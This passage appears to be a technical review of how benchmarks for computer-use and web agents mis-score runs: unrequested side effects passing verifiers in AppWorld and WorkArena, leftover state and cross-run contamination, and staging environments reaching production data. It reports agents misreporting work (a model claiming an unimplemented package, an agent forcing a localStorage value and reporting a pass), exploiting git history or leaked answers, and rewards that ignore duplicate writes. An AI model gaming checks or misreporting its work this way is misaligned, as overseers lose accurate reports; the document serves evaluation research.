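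The judge's recall mostly depended on how many runs it flagged. One version, which received neither the final screenshot nor the final accessibility tree, found 55 of the 72 runs labelled as having side effects, but its precision implies that it flagged about 760 of all 1,106 runs. A version that received the screenshot flagged about 350 runs, roughly a third of the total, and found 23 of the 72, also roughly a third.

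Newer judges do better overall but still have trouble with side effects. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models as judges on recordings of people carrying out long tasks on Windows, Linux and macOS. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded a correct run for each. Swapping the recordings produced runs that looked competent but didn't match the instruction. A swapped run was labeled "bad side effect" if it achieved the goal but also caused harm, risk or unwanted consequences. The extra step is hard to spot because the person took it deliberately, to satisfy the other instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 judged one 195-step run a success even though the person had published changelog content that the swapped-in instruction didn't ask for.

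The best judge was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, which let it open screenshots selectively. On the harder part of the benchmark, it rejected 90.0% of the failed runs but accepted only 71.8% of the correct ones. Abrich reports that it correctly identified the type of mistake in just 24.1% of the 232 runs with the side-effect label, and no other judge scored higher. To count as correct, the judge had to both reject the run and name the right category, so it may have rejected many of the remaining runs for another reason. In those cases the verdict is right, but a developer who reads the explanation may try to fix the wrong problem.

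Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria written before the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric can't list every way a task might go wrong, such as each product an agent might add to a cart or each service it might sign the user up for. The paper recommends a separate pass over the finished run to look for unrequested actions with material effects. Such an action nearly always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the agent's process score only partly, depending on how serious the effect is.

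### Comparing the state before and after a run

A program with access to the stored data doesn't have to infer changes from screenshots. It can save a copy of the data before the run, save another afterwards and list the differences. In the notation of the kettle-and-mug example (D for all differences, R for requested changes, N for necessary ones), the program should accept a run only if both of these hold:

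R ⊆ D (the postcondition) and D ⊆ R ∪ N (the frame condition)

Many verifiers test only whether the agent did what was requested. The original WebArena, for example, checks the agent's answer, the page's address or the content of a page. *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark, re-examines all 812 tasks and checks the state on the server for tasks that change data. Looking up the requested record shows whether the change happened, but to detect a side effect, the program must also check whether records that the task doesn't mention have changed.

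The comparison has to ignore record IDs and timestamps, because they differ from run to run and have no correct value fixed in advance. Suppose a correct run sends payment requests for 20.00 to Ana, Ben and Cem, and another run sends the same requests but sends Cem's twice. Without their IDs and timestamps, Cem's two requests are identical. If the program compares sets, in which each member appears only once, it will find no difference between the runs. It therefore needs to compare multisets, which keep count of identical members. If m(x) is the number of new records with the content x, then m(Cem, 20.00) is 1 in the correct run and 2 in the other.

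A comparison of two copies also misses changes that cancel out, such as a switch that the agent turns on and then off. For each database table, AppWorld keeps a counter that goes up by one for every row that a write adds, updates or removes. Adding a record and then deleting it leaves no difference between the copies, but it raises the counter by two. The counter doesn't show which values changed, so a thorough check needs both the comparison and the counter. Neither covers data outside the database, such as entries in the browser's localStorage.

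AppWorld's tests check explicitly for side effects. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which tables changed, so they would fail if the agent had also deleted a note or created an alarm. They also check that no existing payment request has changed or disappeared, and that each new request matches the share its recipient owes. These checks cover much of the frame condition.

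### Six duplicates in AppWorld

Abrich tested the checks in AppWorld and WorkArena using mutation testing, a software engineering method in which programmers insert faults into working code to see whether the tests catch them. Abrich took a correct run that followed the benchmark's own reference solution and changed one thing in it, such as leaving out the last write, altering a value or repeating a write. The edited run started from a fresh state and used the benchmark's normal actions. A separate program inspected the saved data before the benchmark's verifier graded the run. A pass from the verifier counted as a confirmed error only if the separate program had established that the outcome was wrong.

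The separate check matters because a repeated write often does nothing. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, which came from 16 templates with three variants each. The verifier passed 39 of the runs. In 33 of these, the table counters matched those in the correct run. For example, liking a song a second time added no further write. Abrich left these cases unconfirmed because the counters don't show whether the stored values were right.

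The other six runs, which covered all variants of two templates, created real duplicates. In the work-dinner task, which needs three payment requests, the edited run created a fourth request and an extra notification. In the other task, the agent added the same song to a queue twice. The work-dinner run passed all four of its task's tests and the song-queue run passed all six, because no test counted the new records. The duplicate changed only tables that the correct run also changes, so the check on tables passed. The next work-dinner test stored the new requests in a dictionary with one entry per recipient, so it treated the duplicate and the original as one request. The song-queue test combined song IDs into a set, which keeps only one copy of each ID.

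These gaps are specific to the two templates. In three other templates, including one for sending a text message and one for making a payment, a repeated write also added data, and the tests rejected every duplicate. In the 2024 runs described above, all 29 runs with a repeated payment request failed. In nine, one of the failed tests required exactly one new payment request, the kind of check that the work-dinner task lacks. The other 20 failed only for unrelated reasons.

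To catch the duplicates, Abrich added one assertion to a copy of each affected template's tests. The first requires exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by the requested number of songs. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed the six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 archived agent runs that had passed the original tests, including the one in which the agent started the music without being asked, which can't be detected by counting songs in the queue.

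The following table compares these results with those for WorkArena. The last row shows the outcome when a verifier checked a correct run of a task that differed from its own in one detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

| Planted error | Accepted by AppWorld | Accepted by WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 9 of 93, all harmless |
| Unrequested change | 39 of 48, of which 6 are confirmed errors | 36 of 36, all confirmed errors |
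| Correct run of a nearly identical task | 0 of 43 | 0 of 75 |

The nine harmless cases in WorkArena left out a field whose default value was already the requested one, so the saved record was correct.

### The WorkArena flag

WorkArena has a safeguard designed to catch this kind of error. Some of its tasks ask the agent to fill in and submit a form, such as an incident report. The verifier compares the saved record with the requested values only for the fields that the task names. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the page that sets a flag if any of them changes. Abrich filled one additional field in each edited run, such as the incident's category, and called the verifier once after submission. The verifier accepted all 36 valid runs.

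The flag fails because of where the script keeps it:

1. When the task starts, WorkArena adds its script to the page with the form.
2. The script finds every field that the task doesn't name and listens for a change event from it.
3. The agent changes one of these fields. The browser sends the event, and the script sets the flag in page memory.
4. The agent submits the form. ServiceNow saves the record, including the unrequested value.
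5. The browser loads a new page, which clears the old page's memory and the flag with it.
6. The verifier looks for the flag, finds none and compares the requested fields with the saved record. They match, so the run passes.

The record in the database is wrong throughout steps 4 to 6, but the verifier never compares the field that would show it.

BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena's tasks, can call the verifier after every step of a run instead of only at the end. This gives the verifier a chance to read the flag before submission. Whether it helps depends on the agent, because one step may contain several actions. An agent that fills the extra field and submits the form in the same step still gets only one check, after the new page has loaded. Abrich therefore ran a second experiment in which each field entry was a separate step and so was the final click on the submit button.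 It covered the same 12 fields as the 36 valid runs:

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Rejected before submission |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | Rejected before submission |
| Text field or link to another record | Last | 8 | Full reward |
| None (correct run) | – | 12 | Full reward |

The difference comes from when each field sends its change event. A drop-down list sends it immediately, so the flag is already present when the verifier runs. A text field sends it only when the agent leaves the field. If the agent fills the text field first, the event comes when it fills the next field, and the verifier rejects the run one step late. If the agent fills the text field last, the event comes only when it clicks the submit button, and the flag can appear and disappear within that step, before the verifier runs again.

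Further runs support this explanation. Just before submission, the flag was present in all four runs with a drop-down list and in none of the eight with other kinds of field. After submission, it was gone in all 12, although Abrich did not record the page load itself. The new page usually clears the flag, but in two other runs, which changed the incident's category, the flag somehow survived submission, so the verifier rejected them.

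Abrich repaired a copy of the verifier by making it also write the flag to localStorage, which persists when the page changes. This version rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. WorkArena already uses localStorage to store the new record's ID when the agent submits a form, so that the verifier can find the record. If the verifier runs in a different browser session, it can't find the ID and reports that the form wasn't submitted, even though the record is in the database. Another possible repair, which Abrich did not test, is to compare the saved record's other fields with their default values. This would remove the dependence on the flag but would still cover only one record. Comparing all of ServiceNow's data is harder because several users may be working on the same instance.

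### How far the audit reaches

The six duplicates and 36 form runs show that these errors can pass the checks, but not how often they do. Abrich read the verifiers' source code and designed edits to test for suspected gaps, so the verifiers' acceptance rate of 36 out of 36 doesn't indicate how often they accept typical agent errors. Variants of one template also nearly always received the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to two gaps, each confirmed three times.

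Abrich scheduled 84 pairs of WorkArena runs, each with one edited and one correct run, but only 36 pairs produced valid results. In 27 of the other 48, WorkArena gave every hardware record a new serial number, so the pair failed a check that the verifier's settings had stayed the same. In the remaining 21, the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled. The valid pairs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms. An earlier version of the study had counted nine runs with hardware records as confirmed errors, but Abrich withdrew them after discovering that the test software had overwritten the serial number the verifier expected.

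The study's only author runs a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had the intended effect. The code and evidence are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

The contrast between side effects and other errors could also reflect where Abrich chose to look, but a separate study cited in the paper points in the same direction. Sun (2026) altered the final data of correct runs in three benchmarks and had the official verifiers grade the results. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes. The ten they missed were all unrequested changes to other data, in the ToolSandbox benchmark. Abrich also mentions a WorkArena user who had read the source code and reported that the verifier for deleting a record would still pass a run that also deleted unrelated records.

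### Wrong failures and wrong passes

Other benchmark audits have mostly looked for the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects a run that did the task. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues compared the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with experts' labels. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes, but the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. On WebArena, the checks ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, with success rates of 29.5% and 25.6%, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, at 42.3% to 33.3%. In one typical case, the check rejected a full-sentence answer because it accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

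Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the verifier didn't detect that the agent had completed the task. In the other seven, the task was impossible. One required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

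| Benchmark | Failures examined | Agent had succeeded | Task was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena did best in Dong and colleagues' audit, with no detected errors in 24 verdicts, but its form verifier accepted every run with an extra field in Abrich's first experiment. These results are compatible because the audit examined only recorded failures, so it could not have found a run that passed despite a side effect. A check that compares only specific database fields rarely rejects a correct record, but it also ignores whatever is in the other fields.

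Repairs to benchmarks can have a similar bias. *WebArena Verified* reduces the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the agent it was tested on, partly by replacing simple text matching with comparisons that allow for different formats. Such changes make scores fairer to agents that completed the task, but they don't by themselves lower the score of an agent that also changed something else. Even an expert's success label doesn't guarantee a lower score, since the experts in AgentRewardBench recorded success and side effects separately. A benchmark that reports only the success rate omits the side-effect labels.

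### Rewards from incomplete tests

The same verifiers are also used to train agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. Abrich identified three methods that calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests and train on 90 tasks, three of which are variants of the work-dinner task. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if all tests pass. Entropy-Preserving RL rewards the share of tests that pass. ProCredit adds a bonus for progress on tests that failed at the start. All three rewards depend only on the test results, so a run that sends a payment request twice earns the same reward as the correct run.

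A short calculation shows what this means for training. Suppose the model has sent all the required requests and then repeats the last one with probability q. Let r₁ be the reward if it repeats the request and r₀ the reward if it stops. The expected reward is

J = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

and it changes with q at the rate r₁ − r₀. With the original tests, both rewards are 1 and the difference is zero. On average, training therefore pushes the model neither towards the duplicate nor away from it. If the model already tends to repeat requests, for example because it retries whenever a response is unclear, it has no reason to stop. With the added count assertion and a reward that requires all tests to pass, r₁ falls to 0. The difference is then −1, and training makes the duplicate less likely.

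The reward would no longer be neutral if requests sometimes got lost. Suppose the first request fails with probability p, the model can't tell, and a second attempt always works. Under the original tests, a model that always repeats the request passes every time, while one that never repeats it passes with probability 1 − p, so training favours always repeating, however small p is. If the tests count the requests that go through, a model that always repeats passes only when the first request is lost, so never repeating is better as long as p is below one half. A training environment with realistic network faults could teach agents to create duplicates unless its tests count them.

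Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) trained models on 24 WorkArena tasks, including the forms in Abrich's study, but did not say whether the verifier ran after every step. Even if it did, a run that filled in an unrequested text field last would probably have received the full reward.

Abrich did not train a model, so it is unknown whether training would make either error more common. The paper proposes testing this by training one model on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, using equal computing power, and counting each model's duplicate writes throughout training.

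## How does leftover state make an evaluation wrong?

A verifier that checks every record can still give the wrong result if it reads the data too early or if an earlier run has changed the data. Suppose an agent uploads a file of new prices to a test shop, which displays "Import started" and queues the job. If the verifier reads the product table one second later, it finds the old prices and marks a correct run as a failure. The import may then finish during the next run, in which another agent has to report the price of a lamp. That agent reports the new price, but the verifier compares the answer with the old price and marks this correct run as a failure too.

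Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, name the two requirements that this evaluation breaks. Outcome finality means that later events can't change the result that the score reports. Cross-unit separation means that one unit (whatever the evaluator counts as one observation, usually a run) can't change another's result or relevant starting conditions. When one run does change another in this way, it is called cross-run contamination.

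An evaluation can meet one requirement and fail the other. If the evaluator waits for the import to finish, the first run gets the right score, but the new prices remain in the database for the next run. If each run has its own copy of the shop, the import can't affect the next run, but the verifier may still read the prices before the import finishes.

### Scoring a write before it takes effect

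A run normally ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or actions. Casheekar and Tangirala call this moment the endpoint. The application may keep working after the endpoint, for example on queued jobs, so whether a score taken then is final depends on what it is meant to measure. The measured outcome could be that the new price is visible when the agent stops, that the price changes within 24 hours, or that it eventually changes. A copy of the database from the endpoint can only confirm that the price was visible at that time.

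A success message on the page doesn't prove that a change was saved either. The benchmark in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) scores the data on the server, so a save counts as a failure if the page displays a forged "Saved" message but the change never arrives. But when the run ends, the evaluator can't tell a slow write from a lost one without checking again later or querying the service for the status of the request. An agent deciding whether to retry has the same problem.

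Casheekar and Tangirala tested the effect of timing with a replay. No language model took part. A program repeated a fixed series of tool calls in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use software tools. The calls went to a small web service on the same machine, which acknowledged each write at once but applied it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. The researchers ran each delay 50 times under each of three scoring rules:

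| Scoring rule | What the evaluator does | Successes without delay | Successes with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Reads the value at the endpoint | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| Reconciliation | Waits until the write has a final status, then reads the value | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| Verified cancellation | Cancels a pending write, confirms that it can no longer take effect, then reads the value | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |

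Snapshot scoring counted all 150 delayed writes as failures, including those delayed by only 25 milliseconds, although each would have succeeded moments later. Verified cancellation also recorded 150 failures, but those labels were correct because the cancelled writes never took effect. However, verified cancellation changes the outcome it is supposed to measure. In a control test, the service applied each write before replying, and the endpoint score matched the final score in all 600 runs.

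A one-second pause before scoring would have caught every write in this replay, but it would have been too short for the 90-second delays in Jiapeng Li's study of duplicate writes.

Scoring too early can also count a failed run as a success. For example, a verifier may find the order that the agent was supposed to place, but two minutes later the payment fails and the shop cancels the order. Side effects can also occur after scoring. If an agent accidentally schedules a newsletter, comparing the database before and after the run may show only one new row in the queue, because the emails go out after the verifier has finished.

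When an evaluator can neither wait for a write nor cancel it, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend reporting the run as unresolved, unless every possible ending leads to the same label. For example, a run in which the agent deleted the wrong customer is a failure whether or not a pending receipt arrives. With unresolved runs, the success rate becomes a range. If 70 of 100 runs succeeded, 20 failed and 10 are unresolved, the true rate is between 70% and 80%. Two agents whose ranges overlap can't be ranked from these results. Counting unresolved runs as failures would make the agent that uses slow functions more often look worse than it is.

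### How one run changes the next

The same researchers used pairs of runs to test separation. Run A schedules a write to a value in the service. Run B then begins with fresh task data and sets that value to its own starting value. B counts as a success if its value is still there at the time of scoring. With a delay of 25 milliseconds and a shared service, the following happens:

1. Run A requests the write, and the service acknowledges it.
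2. Run A ends before the write takes effect.
3. Run B sets the value it needs.
4. A's write takes effect and replaces B's value.
5. The evaluator reads the value and marks B as a failure.

B's own actions are the same in every condition, so A's write must be responsible for any difference in B's result.

| Condition | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| Both runs share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
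| Each run stores its value under a separate key | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset between the runs | 0 of 200 |
| A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The 50 unaffected pairs with shared state were the ones without a delay. In those pairs, A's write took effect before B began, so B's setup overwrote it. Shared state still isn't safe for fast writes, because A's change would presumably have remained if B's task had depended on a value that its setup didn't overwrite.

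B's setup is in effect a simple reset, and it failed in all 150 delayed pairs because it ran too early. The verified reset worked because it waited until A's write had a final status, then restored the starting value and checked it. If an evaluator restores a database while old jobs are still in the queue, those jobs may change it again within seconds.

The figure of 150 out of 200, or 75%, comes from the design, because three of the four delays were longer than zero and A changed B's result every time with each of them. It therefore doesn't estimate how often contamination happens. The repetitions only confirmed that the timing was stable. The replay does show that scores can change while the agent's actions stay the same, because the evaluator reads the data at a different time or lets runs share a service.

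### The "alice" example

Contamination distorts the usual statistics, as an invented example shows. A task asks an agent to create a user called "alice" in an administration panel. From a clean start, the agent succeeds 80% of the time. A failed run changes nothing, but once alice exists, the panel doesn't allow a second user with that name, so every later run fails.

With a reset before each run, the two runs are independent, and both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Without a reset, both can never succeed, because the second run can succeed only if the first one failed. The second run therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and the mean success rate over the two runs is (80% + 16%) / 2 = 48% instead of 80%, although the agent is equally capable in both cases.

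The result could also be too high. Suppose the verifier checks only whether alice exists at the end, and no agent deletes her. After one successful run, every later run passes even if the agent does nothing. The second run passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%, and the mean rises to 88%.

| | Reset before each run | No reset, second alice refused | No reset, old alice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
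| Mean success rate | 80% | 48% | 88% |
| Both runs succeed | 64% | 0% | 80% |
| At least one run succeeds | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The last two rows show measures that Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. For independent attempts with success rate p, pass^k equals p to the power of k, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. Without a reset, the attempts aren't independent and the formula doesn't hold. An evaluator who observed the 48% and squared it would predict that both runs succeed 23% of the time, but they never do. In this example pass@2 doesn't show the problem, because it is 96% in all three cases.

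More repetitions make the problem worse. If the panel refuses a second alice, at most one run in a series can succeed, and the mean over n runs is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

For ten runs, this gives 10.0% for both an agent with p = 0.8 and one with p = 0.5, so the evaluation can no longer distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. The order of testing also affects scores. If two agents with p = 0.8 each attempt the task once in the same panel, the expected score is 80% for the first and 16% for the second.

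Counting linked runs as a group gives a more accurate idea of how much evidence there is, but it doesn't correct the results of the affected runs. Casheekar and Tangirala counted each of their 200 pairs as one unit instead of treating the 400 runs as separate observations, but A's write had still changed B in 150 pairs. In the alice example, grouping would leave the mean at 48%.

### Measured effects of the starting state

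The example assumes that a leftover record decides the result completely. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much leftovers affect agents in practice, although they studied programming rather than web applications. They had three models attempt tasks from the benchmarks DeepSWE, where agents change a software project's code, and Terminal-Bench, where agents operate a whole computer through typed commands. From these attempts, the researchers selected 198 final states in which the model had submitted its work as complete but some hidden tests still failed.

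Five other models then attempted the same tasks both from a clean start and from these leftover states. The request, the tests and the limits were identical, and nobody told the models about the earlier attempt. The success rates on DeepSWE were:

| Model | Clean start | Leftover state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
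| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Every model did worse with leftover state, and the ranking changed. Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from last place to second, while Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from first to third. On Terminal-Bench, where the leftover state included installed programs and running virtual machines, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 percentage points.

The leftover work was often nearly right, and in the median DeepSWE case it already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. But the models tended to accept it without comparing it with the request. Between 58.9% and 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs ended with the same tests failing as at the start. In one of these runs, Gemini-3.8-Flash ran the project's own tests, changed no files and reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package. When it started from a clean state, the same model passed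 all 11 of the tests that failed in this run.

These effects are probably larger than those of ordinary leftovers, because Li and colleagues chose unfinished attempts at the same task. A web agent would face a similar situation if it had to create a product page and found one from an earlier run that was nearly complete but had the wrong tax rate. Leftovers from unrelated tasks may often make no difference.

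Leftover state can also help an agent. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to the code, from earlier attempts at the task. Its guide warns that old files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several runs fail for the same reason, so those failures are not independent evidence against the agent.

Some developers link runs on purpose by giving an agent a memory of what it learned from earlier tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) criticises the usual way of testing such web agents, which is a single pass through the tasks in a fixed order. The tasks tend to go from easy to hard, which may favour agents that learn along the way, so the researchers also tested two shuffled orders. Casheekar and Tangirala would treat the whole sequence as the unit, so that one pass through WebArena's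 812 tasks gives a single observation of how well the agent learns.

### What benchmarks document

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which includes a requirement that developers clear all old data and state before a new task starts. Of the ten benchmarks the paper assessed, all but BIRD met this requirement. In BIRD, agents write database queries. The benchmark neither opened its database file in read-only mode nor restored it between runs, so a query that changed data could affect later queries.

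WebArena passed because it runs in Docker containers, which are isolated environments for programs, and clears the state between runs. The assessment cites this design rather than a test of whether any state survived. Zhu and colleagues did fault WebArena on another item, because a rate limit on its forum can lock agents out. Rate limits can also carry over between runs if a forum counts an account's recent posts, since posts from one run then use up part of the next run's allowance.

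It isn't always clear what counts as leftover state. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their item on leftover state with KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where the agent's code could read them. Yet when they assess KernelBench, they pass it on this item and record the problem under a different one, on keeping answers away from agents.

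Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks and similar test protocols, including WebArena, WorkArena and OSWorld. They looked for rules on resetting state, for what happens to unfinished operations, and for evidence that the runs count as separate observations:

| Subject | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or keeping state on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
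| Unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence that runs are separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the protocols specify how to reset the environment, but none fully specifies how to handle work still running when the agent stops. The two "not applicable" cases, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, simulate their services with functions that finish their work before returning, so no changes can arrive after the agent stops.

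WebArena and WorkArena received the same codes: explicit on reset, no report on unfinished operations, and partial evidence of separation. WebArena's operators can restore its sites, but the documentation doesn't cover state outside them. WorkArena's cleanup covers the resources that belong to the task, and the documentation doesn't mention any check that it worked. This kind of cleanup can easily miss side effects. If an agent creates the requested incident report and also changes a colleague's phone number, deleting the report leaves the wrong number in place for the next run.

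One person did all the coding, and nobody repeated it independently. The researchers chose the ten protocols to cover different kinds of lasting effects, so the counts don't describe benchmarks in general. Developers may also have safeguards they never described, so a missing statement doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Five of the ten benchmarks also appear in Zhu and colleagues' assessment, and the coding of those five draws partly on it, so the two studies are not fully independent.

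Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, inspected the code and configuration of 14 evaluation set-ups from 15 public repositories and ran five small tests. When BrowserGym runs WebArena tasks, it gives agents separate browser contexts but uses the same site addresses and shared accounts, so the agents' writes go to the same databases. The scheduling software lowers the risk that one run affects another by respecting dependencies between tasks and not running repeated attempts in parallel. However, a record saved during one run can still be there when a later run starts. Wu and colleagues inferred this from the code and did not test whether one run actually changed another.

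Tests confirmed two ways that one run can affect another in programming benchmarks. Containers that mini-SWE-agent started with its default settings were on the same network, and a program in one could read text from another. In SWE-bench Pro, the scoring program used one working folder for all attempts at a task, so files from one attempt could overwrite those from another. This overwriting can happen after both agents have stopped, so keeping their environments separate doesn't prevent it. A control test on τ-bench's retail tasks found no effect between runs, because each run loaded its own copy of the data.

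### A record of open effects

The log of a run usually shows that the agent requested a change, but not what became of it. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, in which the evaluator lists every operation or resource that may still matter after the endpoint. An entry for the price import from the beginning of this section might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
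| Run and task | Run 17, "Upload the new prices" |
| Initiating event | Step 9, 10:04:12: the agent pressed "Import" |
| Resource and controller | An import job in the shop's queue |
| Observation handle | Job number 4417 |
| Effect status | Pending |
| Possible transition | The job may succeed or fail, which decides the score |
| Cross-run scope | Every run that reads this shop's product table |
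| Verification | 10:04:15: the queue listed the job as pending |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The job number lets the evaluator look up the job in the shop's queue without relying on the agent's report. Suppose the queue lists the job as complete at 10:05:02. The evaluator can now score run 17, but the entry stays open because the new prices are in a table that run 18 will read. The evaluator must restore the table before run 18 or count the two runs as a group. If the job were still unresolved, labelling it that way in the analysis wouldn't stop it, and it could still interfere with a reset.

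Software that relays the agent's actions can fill in much of the record automatically, and the agent can report further effects. But both may miss a job that the server started by itself, so a job may still be pending even when the record is empty. The record is still a proposal, and its only worked example comes from the replay.

### Traces on the open web

Evaluators can reset their own servers but not other people's websites. BrowseComp is a benchmark in which agents search the open web for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. In March 2026, Anthropic reported on its engineering blog that some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into lasting public pages. When an agent searches one of these sites for a clue from a BrowseComp question, the site may create a page whose address contains the agent's search words. Search engines can then list that page, and an agent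 that attempts the same question later may find it.

These pages can show how earlier agents divided the question into parts and which guesses they tried, even if they don't contain the answer. They may also reveal that the question belongs to a test. One agent correctly concluded from them that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle. It is unclear how much this helps or hinders later runs. An agent that follows an earlier guess might save time, or lose time if the guess is wrong.

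Each run can add more pages, and agents with the same question are likely to search for similar phrases. Anthropic found that blocking individual addresses was not enough.

Anthropic also corrected some BrowseComp scores, in this case because agents had found answers that had leaked onto the web. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the best score for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more such cases and marking them wrong. For a version with several agents working together, it found 11 cases and ran those questions again with the leaks blocked. The agents still answered eight correctly. Anthropic did the same with another 11 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five remained correct. An agent whose success was contaminated might have succeeded anyway, so running the task again gives a fairer score than marking it wrong.

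The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber security test in which one agent left accounts and files on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

### Agents that test software

Developers also use web agents to test applications. According to Anthropic's guide, the team behind the coding agent Bolt uses browser agents to try out apps as part of its evaluations. An agent used this way can misjudge the application because of state that the agent itself created.

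For example, a photo editor offers an "Export" button to paying customers. After a payment, the page is supposed to store `plan = "paid"` in localStorage, and the button appears only if that entry exists. Because of a bug, the page never stores it. A developer asks an agent to check that customers can export a photo after upgrading. The agent goes through the upgrade, but the button doesn't appear. It then runs `localStorage.setItem("plan", "paid")` and reloads the page. The button appears, the export works, and the agent reports that the feature passed.

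The export function works once the entry exists, but customers have no way to create the entry. The test was supposed to show that customers could export after the upgrade. Because the agent created the entry with a script that customers can't run, the test showed only that exporting works when the entry is already there.

Forcing a value can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the upgrade works, but the agent skips it to save time and sets the entry by script. The page then treats the customer as paying, while the server still has the account on the free plan. The server rejects the export, and the agent reports a fault that no ordinary customer would encounter. A developer could spend hours looking for the fault in the export code.

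The entry may then affect later tests. If the next test uses the same browser profile and checks that free accounts can't export, the agent will find the export button on the page and report another fault, this time one that the previous agent caused.

Testers often set values by script for good reasons, such as skipping a long introduction or checking that a new version can read data saved by an old one. Customers who used the old version can have such data, so the state is reachable even if the new version would never create it. Setting values this way is reasonable if a separate test confirms that users can reach the same state through the interface, with matching data on the server. In the photo editor, an agent that repeated the test in a fresh profile using only clicks and typing would have found that the button was missing.

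## How can work in a test environment damage production data?

Developers usually let agents try out software in a staging environment, a copy of the application used to test changes before they reach production, the version real users depend on. An agent can delete every order in staging without harming anyone, as long as staging has its own data and its own connections to other services. But the two environments often share some data or connections, and a write to the shared part from one environment then changes the other.

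### Links between staging and production

Work in a test environment can damage production data most directly when the test environment logs in to the production database. For example, if a shop's staging copy still has the production database's address and password in its settings, an agent that presses "Delete test customers" in staging deletes records from the live shop. The page may still display a "STAGING" banner, because the banner doesn't depend on which database the application uses.

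Replit is an online platform where people build applications by describing them to an agent. Until June 2026, copying an app that used Replit's older database system also copied the app's database connection. According to Replit's documentation, both apps and their published versions then used the same database. An agent experimenting in the copy could therefore change the original's live records.

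API tokens can link a test environment to production in a less visible way. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service's programming interface (API) to prove that it has permission to act. It may permit far more than the job it was made for. If a developer creates a token to restart the staging server, but the token covers the whole hosting account, an agent that finds it can also delete the production server.

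Hosting companies store an application's data on volumes, which work like disks attached to a server. If an online shop and its test copy in staging keep product photos on the same volume, deleting a product in staging may also delete its photo file. The live shop would still list the product, but customers would no longer see the picture.

A server cache shared by staging and production can carry changes from one to the other. Suppose both environments store the price of product 17 under the name `price:17`. An agent testing a discount in staging sets the price to 1.00, and live customers see that price until the cached entry expires. Using the name `staging:price:17` in staging would prevent this, but a command that empties the whole cache would still remove production's entries. If the cache also holds login sessions, that command logs out every customer.

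Many developers fill their staging environment with a copy of the production database, because realistic data helps them find more faults. Changing a copied record doesn't change the original, but the copied email addresses and phone numbers belong to real people. If staging is connected to the company's live email service, an agent that tests a payment reminder may send it to thousands of customers. If staging uses a live payment key, an agent that presses "Refund" there moves real money.

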